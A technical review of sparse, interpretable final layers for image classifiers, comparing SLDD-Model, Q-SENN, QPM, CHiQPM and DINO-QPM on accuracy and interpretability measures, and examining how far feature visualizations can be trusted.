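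In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock and colleagues also limited the total number of features to 50, again allowing five per class. Before any retraining, the limit of 50 lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 79.5% on CUB, from 90.9% to 89.3% on Stanford Cars, and from 62.2% to 44.8% on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop is probably because no 50 of the frozen features suit 1,000 such varied classes. A shortage of combinations can't explain it, since there are about 2.1 million ways to pick five features out of 50. Retraining the network recovers most of this loss.

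A low number of features per class can be a bad sign. *QPM* (Norrenbrock et al.) mentions a newer set of ResNet-50 weights, now the default in PyTorch. With frozen features from these weights, a glm-saga layer reaches 66% accuracy on ImageNet using an average of only 1.1 features per class, compared with 58.0% using five features per class from the older weights.

The reason is that many of the newer features are close to being *class detectors*, which respond to one whole class rather than to a property that several classes share. To measure this, Norrenbrock and colleagues add up each feature's activation above its minimum over all training images, then find the largest share that comes from a single class. That share averages 0.6% in the older network and 7.4% in the newer one. An even spread over 1,000 classes would give 0.1%.

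If a feature responds only to gulls, a layer that uses it to recognise gulls is sparse and accurate but explains almost nothing, because the earlier layers have already separated gulls from the other classes. An accuracy figure for a sparse layer therefore means little without both counts and a measure of how specific the features are to single classes.

### Two accuracies for the same number of features

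*Take 5* reports two accuracies on CUB for five features per class without any retraining, 78.0% and 81.8%. Norrenbrock and colleagues took the 78.0% layer directly from the regularization path. To get the 81.8% layer, they started with the densest layer that had at most ten features per class and deleted its smallest weights until an average of five per class remained.

The same difference appears on ImageNet, where the path gives 58.0% and the deletion method 62.2%. Both layers use the same pretrained network, so the extra four points must come from the decision layer. Deletion probably scores higher because the solver fits the ten-feature layer with a weaker penalty, which shrinks the surviving weights less. But deletion can also leave a different set of features and distribute them differently among the classes, so shrinkage may not explain the whole gap.

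Deleting small weights seems to do less harm here than in a dense layer, because the penalty has already removed many near-copies of useful features. The result also means that the path doesn't include the best possible layer with five features per class. The ImageNet accuracies of 58.0% and 62.2% are both lower bounds on what five frozen features per class can achieve. The higher figure is 14 points below the dense layer's accuracy, and it is unclear whether better fitting would close that gap.

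### Why accuracy falls

A sparse layer may lose accuracy because the information about a class is spread over many features. Suppose 100 independent features each differ between two equally common classes by 0.3 standard deviations. A layer that uses all of them is right 93% of the time. With 20 features it is right 75% of the time, and with five only 63%. If five features each differed by 1.34 standard deviations instead, those five alone would be enough for 93%. A dense layer is equally accurate in both cases, so we can't tell from its accuracy how well a sparse one will do.

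*Supervised Dimensionality Reduction Revisited* (2026) provides some evidence that the features of modern networks are spread out like this. On CUB, a dense classifier using all 384 features of a small DINOv2 network reached 87.73% accuracy. Linear discriminant analysis, which compresses the features into at most one dimension fewer than there are classes, removed about half of the dimensions and lowered accuracy to 85.61%. But each new dimension is a weighted sum of all 384 original features, so a person would still have to interpret all 384. The paper concludes that transformers such as DINOv2 encode information about classes in a more distributed way than convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. This fits the idea that selecting individual features hurts accuracy, but the experiment did not test selection.

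Correlation between features can decrease or increase the accuracy lost to sparsity. If two features are near-copies, dropping one hardly affects accuracy. But sometimes the useful information is in the small difference between them. Suppose feature B measures the brightness of a photo, with a standard deviation of 5, and feature A equals the brightness plus 1 for gulls and minus 1 for crows. A alone identifies the bird correctly 58% of the time, B alone is no better than guessing, and A minus B is always right. A sparse layer has to use two of its five features on this pair, and their weights have to be large and opposite, which the penalty discourages.

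The third possible cause is the shrinkage of the remaining weights. Shrinking every weight and constant by the same proportion would not change any prediction, but the lasso subtracts roughly the same amount from each weight. Suppose the gull class has one feature with a weight of 0.50 and the crow class has two with weights of 0.35. If all three features equal 1, crow scores 0.70 and gull scores 0.50, so the layer predicts crow. Subtracting 0.30 from each weight reduces crow's score to 0.10 and gull's to 0.20, so the layer predicts gull. This shrinkage therefore lowers the scores of classes that depend on several moderately useful features more than the scores of classes with one strong feature.

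### What refitting would reveal

Refitting the selected features without the absolute-value penalty could separate the effect of shrinkage from the other causes. If the ImageNet layer's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 62% or more, shrinkage would account for a loss at least as large as the gap between the two methods in *Take 5*. If accuracy stayed near 58%, the problem would be the choice of features, or five features would be too few.

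On a small task such as SST, we could tell these last two causes apart by comparing the refitted layer with the best layer an exact solver finds using the same number of features. If the exact solver's layer were much more accurate, the lasso would have picked the wrong features. *Take 5* reports no such refit, so we can't tell from its results how much each cause contributes to the 18 points on ImageNet.

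The refit would need more care on CUB, which has only about 30 training images per class, because the network has already learned to classify those images. Without a penalty, the weights could grow almost without limit to fit them more closely. A small squared penalty would prevent this without setting any weights to zero.

### Newer networks

The results on newer networks are less direct. Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026), in *DINO-QPM*, fit a dense linear layer to 768 frozen DINOv2 features and reach 87.9% accuracy on CUB and 91.7% on Stanford Cars. They also build layers with five features per class, but these use 512 new features that a small trainable network, usually with four layers, computes from the DINOv2 features.

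This trainable part matters much more when the decision layer is sparse. When Zimmermann and colleagues varied its depth on CUB, additional layers made no measurable difference to the dense version's accuracy but raised the sparse version's considerably, especially when the input was DINOv2's features for small image patches. DINOv2's features seem to contain the necessary information, but not in a form that a layer with five features per class can use directly. However, the sparse layer in this experiment allows only weights of 0 and 1, which is stricter than the elastic net. Running glm-saga on the 768 original features would be a more direct test and would take little compute. The same test would be useful for DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, and for CLIP, a network trained on captioned images.

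These accuracies are not comparable across papers, even for the same network and dataset. A dense ResNet-50 scores 86.6% on CUB in *QPM*, which crops each photo to the bird, but 83.9% in *DINO-QPM*, which does not. *Take 5* also reports 86.6%, using larger images. The 2.7-point difference between *QPM* and *DINO-QPM* is larger than the accuracy that the 2021 sparse layer loses on ImageNet.

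## Adapting the features to a very sparse layer

With frozen features, a layer limited to five features per class loses about 18 points of accuracy on ImageNet. The network can win most of them back if it is allowed to change its features to suit the layer. Norrenbrock and various colleagues have built a series of models on this idea, all with roughly the same recipe:

1. Train a network with an ordinary dense decision layer, or download one.
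2. Choose about 50 of its features and assign about five of them to each class.
3. Fix this sparse layer and retrain the rest of the network, usually for 40 passes through the data.

The third step, retraining, greatly improves accuracy. In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock and colleagues get 44.8% on ImageNet with 50 frozen features and 72.8% after retraining. With all 2,048 features available to the layer, retraining raises accuracy from 62.2% to 76.7%, slightly above the dense network's 76.1%. The comparison with the dense network favors the sparse layer, however, because the dense network was used as downloaded, without the 40 extra passes.

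Retraining changes the features, so the new model's explanations are a poor guide to faults in the original network. The new model is instead useful as a replacement classifier.

### Fewer features than classes

The frozen five-feature layers showed that limiting the features per class is not enough to make classes share them. With 50 features in total and five per class, each feature serves an average of 20 of the 200 bird species in CUB, or 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet.

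Sharing features between classes discourages one kind of useless feature, the class detector. Suppose a feature has the same positive weight for gulls, terns and 18 other birds. If it responds only to gulls, a photo of a tern gets support from just four of the tern's five features, and the classifier makes more mistakes on terns. Retraining therefore pushes the feature to respond to the other 19 species too. Ideally, it would detect something all 20 have in common. But it could also become another kind of useless feature, a polysemantic one, which responds to the gull's beak, the wren's tail and 18 other unrelated things. The training error would be just as low.

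*QPM* compares its model with PIP-Net, an image classifier that learns small, typical image parts. PIP-Net also has a sparse last layer, but it doesn't limit the total number of features. It uses 731 features on CUB, and on average 24.4% of a feature's activation comes from a single species. For QPM's 50 features, the share is 3.0%. A feature that responded equally to 20 species and to nothing else would have a share of 5%, so QPM's features must also be active on many birds they are not assigned to.

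The same measure is even lower, at 2.2%, for the frozen five-feature layer. The layer assigns most of the frozen features to a single species each, even though the features are not class detectors.

### Why five?

These papers justify five features per class with a 1956 article by the psychologist George Miller, which put the limit of what people can handle at "seven, plus or minus two". This is weak support, because Miller was writing about how many digits or words people can repeat after hearing them once, and how many tones they can tell apart. Someone reading an explanation can look back at the features. How hard the features are to understand probably matters more than whether there are five or eight.

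Accuracy is a better argument for using five features per class. In *Take 5*, accuracy hardly depends on the number of features per class until that number drops below five, so five is about as low as one can go without losing much accuracy. But the results in *QPM* give no reason to prefer five to ten. With ten features per class, accuracy rises from 85.1% to 85.7% on CUB and from 74.2% to 74.5% on ImageNet, and most of the paper's own measures of interpretability also improve.

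Testing whether readers cope better with five features would require experiments with people. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) say in *Q-SENN* that such experiments are needed to measure interpretability.

### SLDD-Model and the diversity loss

*Take 5* calls its model the SLDD-Model, for "sparse low-dimensional decision". It uses glm-saga to choose the 50 features one at a time and to fit the sparse layer. Its main new part is a *diversity loss*, which Norrenbrock and colleagues add to the training objective so that the few features a class depends on do not all respond to the same part of the image.

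The loss uses the grid of numbers that the network averages to get each feature. For feature i at position p in the grid, define

sᵢₚ = softmax(mᵢ)ₚ · (fᵢ / max f) · (|Wₖᵢ| / ‖Wₖ‖)

Here mᵢ is the grid, and the softmax turns it into positive shares that add up to 1. The second factor compares the feature's value with the largest feature value for this image. The third is the size of its weight for the predicted class k, relative to all of that class's weights. The training objective is then

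cross-entropy − β Σₚ maxᵢ sᵢₚ

with β = 0.196 for ResNet-50. At each position only the largest s counts, so two features that peak in the same place gain nothing from each other.

If two equally important features on a grid with four positions both have the shares 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the maxima add up to 1.0, ignoring the last two factors. If the second feature peaks at the second position instead, the maxima are 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. These add up to 1.6, so the objective rewards the second arrangement.

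For the final 50-feature models, the diversity loss raised accuracy from 83.4% to 84.0% on CUB and from 91.1% to 92.0% on Stanford Cars. It also raised *diversity@5* on CUB from 46.5% to 72.6%. This measure applies the same sum of maxima to the five features with the highest weights and divides by five. The increase is expected because the loss is a weighted version of the measure.

The measure is also flawed because larger numbers in the grid give the softmax sharper peaks. Multiplying a feature by ten therefore changes its diversity without changing where it activates. PIP-Net's features are extremely local, yet they scored 20.5% on CUB, where 20% is the minimum. In *QPM*, Norrenbrock and colleagues divide each grid by its average absolute value before applying the softmax, which raises PIP-Net's score to 99.1%.

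Neither version measures whether features have different meanings. The colour and the pattern of a wing are different properties, but the loss discourages a model from using both because they are in the same place.

### Q-SENN's plus, minus or zero

In an SLDD-Model, the weights can still take any value. Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.9 for gulls and 0.3 for terns. When the feature rises, the gull score increases more than the tern score, so training can separate the two classes by making the feature respond more strongly to gulls. That turns a shared feature back into something like a gull detector. With equal weights, a rise in the feature adds the same amount to both scores, so it cannot separate the classes.

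Q-SENN therefore restricts each weight to +α, −α or 0. Norrenbrock and colleagues start from the layer with the weakest penalty on the glm-saga path and keep the largest weights by size, an average of five per class. They set the size of each remaining weight to α, the average size of all the remaining weights, without changing its sign. If the weights are 0.9, 0.5, −0.4, 0.1 and −0.05 and three are kept, α is 0.6 and the new weights are 0.6, 0.6, −0.6, 0 and 0.

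They then retrain the network, fit a new layer to the changed features, and repeat, for four rounds in all. The idea is that each feature has to work for many classes after retraining, so a link that depended on a coincidence in one class no longer fits well and can be dropped in the next round.

The paper tests the two changes separately. One of its measures, *dependence*, is the most important feature's share of a prediction, using the absolute values of the contributions. Five equal contributions would give a dependence of 20%. On CUB, restricting the weights lowers Q-SENN's dependence from 46.8% to 30.0%, which spreads each decision more evenly over its features.

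Restricting the layer to equal weights lowers another measure, *alignment*. For each feature, alignment is the largest rise in activation when a bird attribute, such as "red wing", is present, divided by the feature's average activation. Q-SENN scores 2.2, compared with 3.1 without the restriction and 1.7 without the repeated refitting. These scores suggest that equal weights make the layer easier to read but its features harder to match with attributes that people use.

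### QPM's quadratic program

Both earlier models choose features greedily and then assign them to classes. QPM, the "quadratic programming enhanced model", does both at once. It also uses an even simpler layer, in which every weight is 0 or 1, every class has exactly five features, and there are no constants, so a class score is the sum of five features.

Let sᵢ be 1 if the model keeps feature i, and wₖᵢ be 1 if it assigns feature i to class k. Norrenbrock and colleagues look for the choices that maximize

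Σₖ Σᵢ aₖᵢwₖᵢsᵢ − Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ bᵢsᵢ

The first term rewards assigning features to classes they correlate with. The number aₖᵢ is the correlation, over the training images, between feature i and a label that is 1 for class k and 0 for the others. The second term penalizes keeping two features that correlate with the same classes, and rᵢⱼ measures this similarity. The third favours features with a sharp peak in their grid, though a user can replace it with another preference. The program is *quadratic* because it multiplies unknowns by each other.

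There are three constraints:

- The model keeps exactly 50 features.
- Each class gets exactly five of them.
- No two classes get the same five.

The last one leaves plenty of room, since 50 features allow 2,118,760 different sets of five.

Choosing features jointly can give a better set than choosing them greedily. Suppose the model may keep two of three features, which score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9 on their own. The first overlaps with each of the others, which lowers the total for either pair by 0.5, while the second and third do not overlap. A greedy method takes the highest-scoring feature first and ends up with 1.4 whichever feature it adds. Choosing jointly selects the other two, which total 1.8. In practice the benefit is largest when there are few features. With only 20 in total, QPM is about 1.5 points more accurate on CUB than the greedy methods.

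For CUB, the program has 2,048 unknowns for the selection and 200 × 2,048 = 409,600 for the assignment. Gurobi first solves a looser problem that fixes only the total number of assignments. It then adds constraints for the classes that have too few features or the same set as another class, and solves again. On an ordinary processor, this usually takes less than four hours for CUB or Stanford Cars and about 11 hours for ImageNet. The number of training images doesn't affect the solver, because the correlations already summarize the images. On ImageNet, going from the dense network to the final model, including retraining, takes about 4,260 minutes for QPM and 7,100 for the SLDD-Model.

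The paper's claim that the result is optimal applies only to the simplified problem. When Norrenbrock and colleagues gave the solver three days for the full problem on CUB, it found solutions that scored 0.5% higher, and the best possible ones could be at most 3.7% higher. After retraining, the models that used the solutions it found were 0.1 points less accurate. The assignment with the best score may not produce the best classifier, because the program scores the features before retraining changes them.

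One limitation of QPM is that it allows only positive weights. If every bird in a dataset but one had a black beak, the simplest description of the exception would be "no black beak". QPM can't express that, and might have to assign the black-beak feature to all the other birds instead.

### Comparing two species

QPM's simple layer pays off most when two classes share four of their five features. The Shiny Cowbird and the Bronzed Cowbird are such a pair in one of the models, which tells them apart by the Bronzed Cowbird's red eye. Call the shared features f₁ to f₄, the red-eye feature f₅, and the Shiny Cowbird's own feature f₆. Then

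y(Bronzed) − y(Shiny) = (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄ + f₅) − (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄ + f₆) = f₅ − f₆

Suppose the shared features add up to 4.0 in a photo, with f₅ = 2.0 and f₆ = 0.3. The scores are 6.0 and 4.3, and the Bronzed Cowbird wins by 1.7. If a leaf hides the eye and f₅ falls to −0.4, the scores are 3.6 and 4.3, and the model gets the bird wrong. (Features can be negative because the method standardizes them.) The shared features don't affect this comparison. In a layer with arbitrary weights they would, because each could count a little more for one species than for the other.

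A reader can therefore predict some mistakes. On ImageNet, a QPM distinguishes Rottweilers from Dobermans by the head, and the paper shows that it can confuse them when the head is hidden or at an awkward angle. The Black and Tan Coonhound has the head features of both breeds, and the model sometimes confuses it with them when little besides the head is visible. These are selected examples, and they depend on the reader interpreting the head features correctly.

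Such close pairs are also rare. QPM produces about 26 among the 19,900 pairs of species in CUB. Random sets of five would produce about two, so the method finds some real similarity, but most species aren't in any such pair.

### CHiQPM's class hierarchy and sets

In *CHiQPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) force the program to create more of these pairs. They list the pairs of classes that are most similar according to the dense network, 100 pairs for CUB, and require the classes in each pair to share exactly four of their five features. After finding a first solution, they relax this requirement so that the final model must have at least 100 close pairs, but not necessarily the listed ones.

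This creates a problem during retraining. The slope of the cross-entropy loss for a feature is the sum of the errors (predicted probability minus 1 or 0) of the classes that use it. For example, suppose the model gives a photo of a Bronzed Cowbird 60% Bronzed, 39.9% Shiny and 0.1% everything else. The slope for the red-eye feature is 0.60 − 1 = −0.40. For a feature that only these two species use, it is −0.40 + 0.399 = −0.001. Training therefore pushes the red-eye feature 400 times as hard, so that feature may learn to respond to anything that Bronzed Cowbirds happen to have. In the paper's own example, the ratio is about 4,000.

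CHiQPM adds a *feature grounding loss* to counter this. It rewards a high average for the correct class's five features and a low average for the other 45, relative to the largest feature. It pushes all five equally. On CUB, the loss raised alignment from 3.0 to 3.8 and reduced the share of features active on a test image from 39.9% to 22.3%, with no change in accuracy. The model also replaces negative feature values with zero, so it adds up only positive evidence.

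Because classes share features, a single prediction can be explained as a hierarchy. The method ranks each class's five features by how active they are on the image. Classes with the same top feature form a large group, those with the same top two form a smaller one, and so on down to the predicted class alone. In one example, from a model with three features per class, the two most active features narrow the options to five species of black bird. The third feature responds to a red eye, but the eye in the photo is pale, so the feature is barely active. The model then returns a group of black bird species, including the correct one, instead of a single species.

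*Conformal prediction*, a method for choosing sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate, determines how far up the hierarchy to go. Norrenbrock and colleagues set aside ten test images per class. For each image, they score the correct class by how much activation it shares with the predicted class along the hierarchy, then choose a threshold that, for example, 90% of these scores pass. For a new image, the set contains every class whose score passes the threshold. If new images are like the ones set aside, the set will contain the correct class at least 90% of the time on average. The guarantee does not hold for each species separately, so the rate could be higher for easy birds and much lower for hard ones.

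The table compares the average number of classes in these sets with the average for THR, a standard method that includes every class whose probability is above a threshold.

| Dataset | Target rate | CHiQPM's hierarchy | THR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 88% | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| CUB | 90% | 1.73 | 1.32 |
| CUB | 95% | 9.05 | 2.41 |
| ImageNet | 80% | 1.42 | 1.16 |
| ImageNet | 85% | 4.58 | 1.87 |

At modest targets, the hierarchy barely increases the size of the sets. At a 95% target on CUB, the sets are nearly four times as large as those without it, because the method has to move up to big groups to catch the last few mistakes. A list of nine similar birds may still be more useful to an expert than two or three unrelated ones, but the paper did not test this with experts.

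### Accuracy and structural grounding

*CHiQPM* also reports results for all these models with ResNet-50. Every retrained model in the table has 50 features in total and five per class.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | CUB accuracy | Stanford Cars accuracy | Structural grounding, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 76.1% | 86.6% | 92.1% | 34.0% |
| Frozen sparse | 58.0% | 78.0% | 86.8% | 2.5% |
| SLDD-Model | 72.7% | 84.5% | 91.1% | 29.2% |
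| Q-SENN | 74.3% | 84.7% | 91.5% | 23.4% |
| QPM | 74.2% | 85.1% | 91.8% | 47.9% |
| CHiQPM | 75.3% | 85.3% | 91.9% | 75.0% |

Retraining recovers between 14.7 and 17.3 of the 18.1 points that the frozen layer loses on ImageNet. The differences between the retrained models are much smaller and depend on the network. With a Swin Transformer instead of ResNet-50, the SLDD-Model scores 85.3% on CUB and QPM scores 85.0%. QPM's main advantage over the older models is therefore its simpler layer. The ImageNet gaps to the dense network may also be slightly too small, since the dense network again had no extra training.

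*Structural grounding* measures whether a model gives similar decision-layer weights to bird species that look alike. For each species, CUB's annotations give the fraction of photos in which people saw each of the 312 attributes. Norrenbrock and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between these fractions for every pair of species and take the 25 most similar pairs. For the same pairs, they compute the cosine similarity between the species' weights in the decision layer. Structural grounding is the sum of the weight similarities divided by the sum of the attribute similarities.

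In QPM, the cosine similarity of two species is the number of features they share divided by five. If the attribute similarity is about 0.97 for all 25 pairs, as it is for the two cowbirds, then QPM's score of 47.9% corresponds to an average of 2.3 shared features per lookalike pair, and CHiQPM's score corresponds to 3.6. The frozen sparse layer scores 2.5% because it describes almost every species with its own features, even when two species differ only in the eye.

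The measure ignores all the other pairs, so a layer that gave every species the same weights would score over 100%, although it couldn't tell any of them apart. CHiQPM's high score is also partly due to its design, since the method forces similar classes to share features. But it chooses those classes using similarities computed from the dense network, so the score still shows that these similarities agree fairly well with the human annotations.

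QPM does not keep its lead over the other models on ImageNet. ImageNet lacks the needed annotations, so Norrenbrock and colleagues used CLIP's text encoder to estimate class similarity from the class names. With this estimate, the SLDD-Model scores 36.9%, QPM 34.5% and the dense network 17.9%. But the estimate is poor, since it ranks "hog" and "tank" as more alike than "Rottweiler" and "Doberman".

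A third measure, *contrastiveness*, is high if a feature is clearly either on or off. It measures how little two bell curves fitted to the feature's values overlap. On CUB, QPM scores 96.0% and CHiQPM 99.9%, compared with 74.4% for the dense ResNet-50. But a dense Swin Transformer scores 98.3%, and a feature that is exactly zero on most images will score well almost automatically. A high score is weak evidence that a person could understand the feature.

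### When backgrounds mislead

TravelingBirds is a version of CUB that tests whether a classifier relies on the background. In the training images, each species always appears in front of the same kind of scene. In the test images, the scenes are random, so a model that learned to recognize a bamboo forest instead of the bird will fail. The table shows the accuracies that *Q-SENN* reports for three networks.

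| Model | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 39.4% | 45.1% | 47.9% |
| Frozen sparse | 36.0% | 42.7% | 45.7% |
| SLDD-Model | 64.1% | 56.1% | 51.9% |
| Q-SENN | 67.3% | 59.6% | 50.5% |

The frozen sparse layer does no better than the dense one. It can only draw on features that already respond to the background, and those features help predict the class on the training images. Retraining improves ResNet-50 by 28 points, DenseNet-121 by 14.5 and Inception-v3 by only 2.6.

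Norrenbrock and colleagues argue that a model with few features doesn't have the capacity to learn a separate background for each class. A feature shared by 20 species, each with its own scene, is more useful if it detects something about the birds. In their experiments, reducing the number of features per class improved accuracy on TravelingBirds. But the dense baseline was trained without the diversity loss, which pushes features towards different parts of the image, so some of the gain could come from the loss. Testing a dense network with the same loss and the same extra training would separate the two effects. The restriction to equal weights does not seem to help here, as Q-SENN scores 70.0% without it.

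In *QPM*, the dense ResNet-50 reaches 33.8% and QPM 64.7% on uncropped images, a gap of 31 points. Cropping the images to the bird removes much of the misleading background and raises the figures to 59.5% and 75.7%, which narrows the gap to 16 points.

A user who notices that a model uses the background can also steer it towards other features. When Norrenbrock and colleagues changed the third term of the quadratic program to favour features that peak near the centre of the image, accuracy without cropping rose from 64.7% to 68.9%, but accuracy on the normal CUB images fell by 0.5 points.

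### Back to a frozen network with DINO-QPM

Retraining a whole network takes a lot of computation, and it means a large pretrained network such as DINOv2 can no longer be used as it is. In *DINO-QPM*, Zimmermann and colleagues leave DINOv2 frozen and train a small network, the *adapter*, between it and the sparse layer. DINOv2 divides an image into 256 patches and describes each with 768 numbers. The adapter turns these into 512 numbers per patch, which are averaged over the patches to give 512 features. The quadratic program picks 50 of these features and assigns five to each class. The adapter is then retrained to suit the sparse layer. One pass through the data takes 6 seconds, compared with 40 for a QPM based on ResNet-50.

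With five features per class, the sparse model reaches 88.3% accuracy on CUB and 94.0% on Stanford Cars. A *linear probe*, a dense linear layer on DINOv2's frozen summary of the image, uses 768 features per class and reaches 87.9% and 91.7%. At first sight, the sparse model is more accurate with far fewer features per class.

However, the comparison is uneven. The probe for CUB has 768 × 200 = 153,600 weights and can only compute weighted sums of DINOv2's features. The adapter has about 11 million weights at the widths given in the paper, and it can compute new features that no linear layer could. Zimmermann and colleagues also note that their probe scores lower than the one in the original DINOv2 paper, which combined the outputs of several layers. The 0.4-point lead might disappear against a stronger probe.

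Comparing DINO-QPM with a dense layer on the same adapter should be fairer. The dense version reaches only 78.1% on CUB, ten points less than the sparse one. Removing weights alone seems unlikely to add ten points, and the two versions also differ in their training. The sparse one gets another 50 passes and an extra penalty that pushes the patch values towards zero, and the paper finds that this penalty raises accuracy substantially. Training a dense layer with the same penalty and number of passes would show how much of the gap is due to sparsity.

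The adapter clearly matters, but it doesn't explain the whole result. With the older selection methods in a nearly identical setup, Zimmermann and colleagues got 84.6% using the SLDD-Model's and 85.4% using Q-SENN's. The choice and assignment of features therefore make a difference of around three or four points here, more than on ResNet-50.

They also introduce *plausibility*, the share of a model's activation that falls on the bird or within one patch of it. DINO-QPM scores 95.0% and the linear probe 42.6%. But a variant that computes its features from DINOv2's summary of the whole image scores 99.2%, even though its maps are not used in the prediction. Even in the main version, DINOv2 mixes information between patches, so a feature that is active on the beak may depend on something elsewhere in the image.

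The method also works much better on some networks than on others. The table shows its accuracy on CUB.

| Frozen network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original DINO, base size | 37.1% |
| DINOv2, small | 83.4% |
| DINOv2, base | 88.3% |
| DINOv2, base, without register tokens | 83.3% |
| DINOv2, large | 86.5% |

(*Register tokens* are extra slots where the network can store information about the whole image, so that it doesn't overwrite patches for this purpose.)

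Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the patches of some networks contain too little information about the image as a whole. They measure this by the cosine similarity between the average patch and the network's summary of the image. The similarity is 43.9% for the base DINOv2 and 8.9% for the original DINO, which is consistent with their suspicion. But it is only 2.2% for the large DINOv2, which still reaches 86.5%, so this cannot be the main reason for the original DINO's 37.1%. They also note that the original DINO does badly on CUB even with a linear probe. If the frozen network has not learned to distinguish similar birds, an adapter trained on about 30 photos per species is unlikely to make up for it.

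## Whether the selected features can be understood

A sparse decision layer gives a short list of features for each class, but the features are unlabeled. Someone has to work out what each one responds to, and the list is hard to understand when those interpretations are unclear.

### Reading a single feature

The simplest way to interpret a feature is to look at the images that give it its highest values. If the top nine all show webbed feet, the feature is probably related to webbed feet. But the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) warns that nine images may show just one of several things a feature responds to. It can also be unclear which part of the images matters, since photos of webbed feet often show water too. Nine images are especially few for a QPM on ImageNet, where the average feature is used for 100 classes.

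*Feature visualization* creates an image instead of searching for one. It starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the feature's value. On a standard network, this tends to produce fine-grained, meaningless patterns. Wong and colleagues therefore use Lucid, a software library that penalizes abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and favours images that still activate the feature after small transformations. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cautions that such hand-designed rules may add their own biases.

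LIME normally explains a class score, but Wong and colleagues use it to explain the value of a feature. They take the test image where the feature's value is highest, divide it into patches of similar pixels, and fit a linear model that predicts the feature's value from which patches are present. The patches with the largest weights show which part of the image activates the feature.

For text, LIME gives each word in a sentence a weight for its effect on the feature. Wong and colleagues average each word's weight over all the validation sentences that contain it, and show the 30 highest-scoring words as a word cloud. A word that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs a hundred times, so a single odd sentence can put a rare word in the cloud. The averages also lose context, because "good" and "not good" both count towards "good".

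### Quills and film reviews

Wong and colleagues use these methods to compare the features that the dense and sparse layers rely on. For the ImageNet class "quill", they show five features from each layer, drawn at random from those with the highest weights. The sparse layer's features seem to respond to things like a feathery texture and a glass bottle in the background. The dense layer's features are less obviously related to quills.

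The text example is more striking. In the sparse layer, the three strongest features for positive sentiment in film reviews respond to positive words. In the dense layer, the second strongest feature for positive sentiment responds to negative words, possibly because other features cancel its effect. A feature's weight in a dense layer can depend more on the other features than on what it responds to.

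The sparse and dense layers are trained on the same frozen features, so sparsity changes which features get large weights but does not make any single feature clearer. The evidence is also limited to a few examples, which Wong and colleagues interpreted themselves.

The quill images come from the robust ResNet-50. Wong and colleagues chose it for their main examples because visualizations of standard networks are often hard to read, possibly because those networks rely on patterns people can't make sense of. With the robust network, simply optimizing the pixels produces a meaningful image. But this network is about 13 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet than the standard one, so the clearest images show the features of a network few people would choose to use.

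### Can synthesized images be trusted?

A clear image of a feature doesn't necessarily help people predict what the feature will do. Roland Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this with 323 online participants in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). Participants saw nine reference images for one unit of a standard network, then two copies of a photo, each with a square covering a different part. They had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

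Guessing would give 50% accuracy. People scored 60% without reference images, 67% with synthesized ones, and 66% to 67% with strongly activating photos and other alternatives. The synthesized images therefore helped a little, but no more than photos did. An earlier experiment, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), found photos more helpful than synthesized images, and in it experts did no better than lay people.

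In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network processes synthesized images the same way as photos. They generated an image for each class score of Inception-V1, an image classifier, and compared its activations in every layer with those for real photos of that class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photos of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photos of different classes. The synthesized images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network. A synthesized cat can get a high "cat" score while activating quite different units from a real cat. A robust network might do better than this standard one.

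Geirhos and colleagues also built networks whose visualizations are unrelated to how they process photos, and these networks lost almost no accuracy. An auditor who did not train a network therefore can't rely on visualizations alone.

Geirhos and colleagues' third result is a proof that, without strong assumptions about the network, no way of using the images that maximize and minimize a feature to predict its value on another image is guaranteed to beat always guessing the midpoint. Suppose a feature has its maximum of 10 on a synthesized webbed foot and its minimum of 0 on a grey square. Its value on a photo of a duck could be 9 or 1, since both are consistent with those two images, and the midpoint guess would be 5. This is a worst-case result, and the 67% in the human experiment suggests that visualizations of real networks do carry some information. Geirhos and colleagues recommend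 using visualizations for exploration and always together with real examples.

Choosing which visualization to show is another problem. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) synthesizes images for a model of brain responses. For a brain area that responds to faces, the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like, and the paper recommends choosing representative images by eye. Choosing by eye gives nicer pictures, but it can make a feature look easier to understand than it is.

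### Why sparsity depends on the axes

All these methods examine one neuron at a time. They assume that the network stores each concept in a single neuron, which is not the only possibility. For any invertible matrix R,

Wf = (WR⁻¹)(Rf)

Here Rf is a list of new features, each a weighted sum of the old ones, and WR⁻¹ holds the matching weights. Using them leaves the class scores unchanged for every input, so a dense layer can be rewritten in terms of infinitely many sets of features, and the neurons are only one such set. But rewriting a sparse layer this way usually makes it dense.

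Suppose a network represents two concepts, webbed feet (u) and a long tail (v), with two neurons:

f₁ = 0.71(u + v)

f₂ = 0.71(u − v)

If f₁ and f₂ are the axes of a graph, the direction for webbed feet lies halfway between them, at 45 degrees. The class "duck" depends only on webbed feet, so its score should be u = 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂, where 0.71 is 1/√2, rounded.

| Photo | u | v | f₁ | f₂ | Duck score |
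|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet only | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Long tail only | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 0 | 2 |

The class depends on one concept, but the layer needs two neurons to represent it. A layer that kept only f₁ would give the first two photos the same score. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives a new feature, 0.71(f₁ + f₂), that equals u, so "duck" then needs a single weight of 1.

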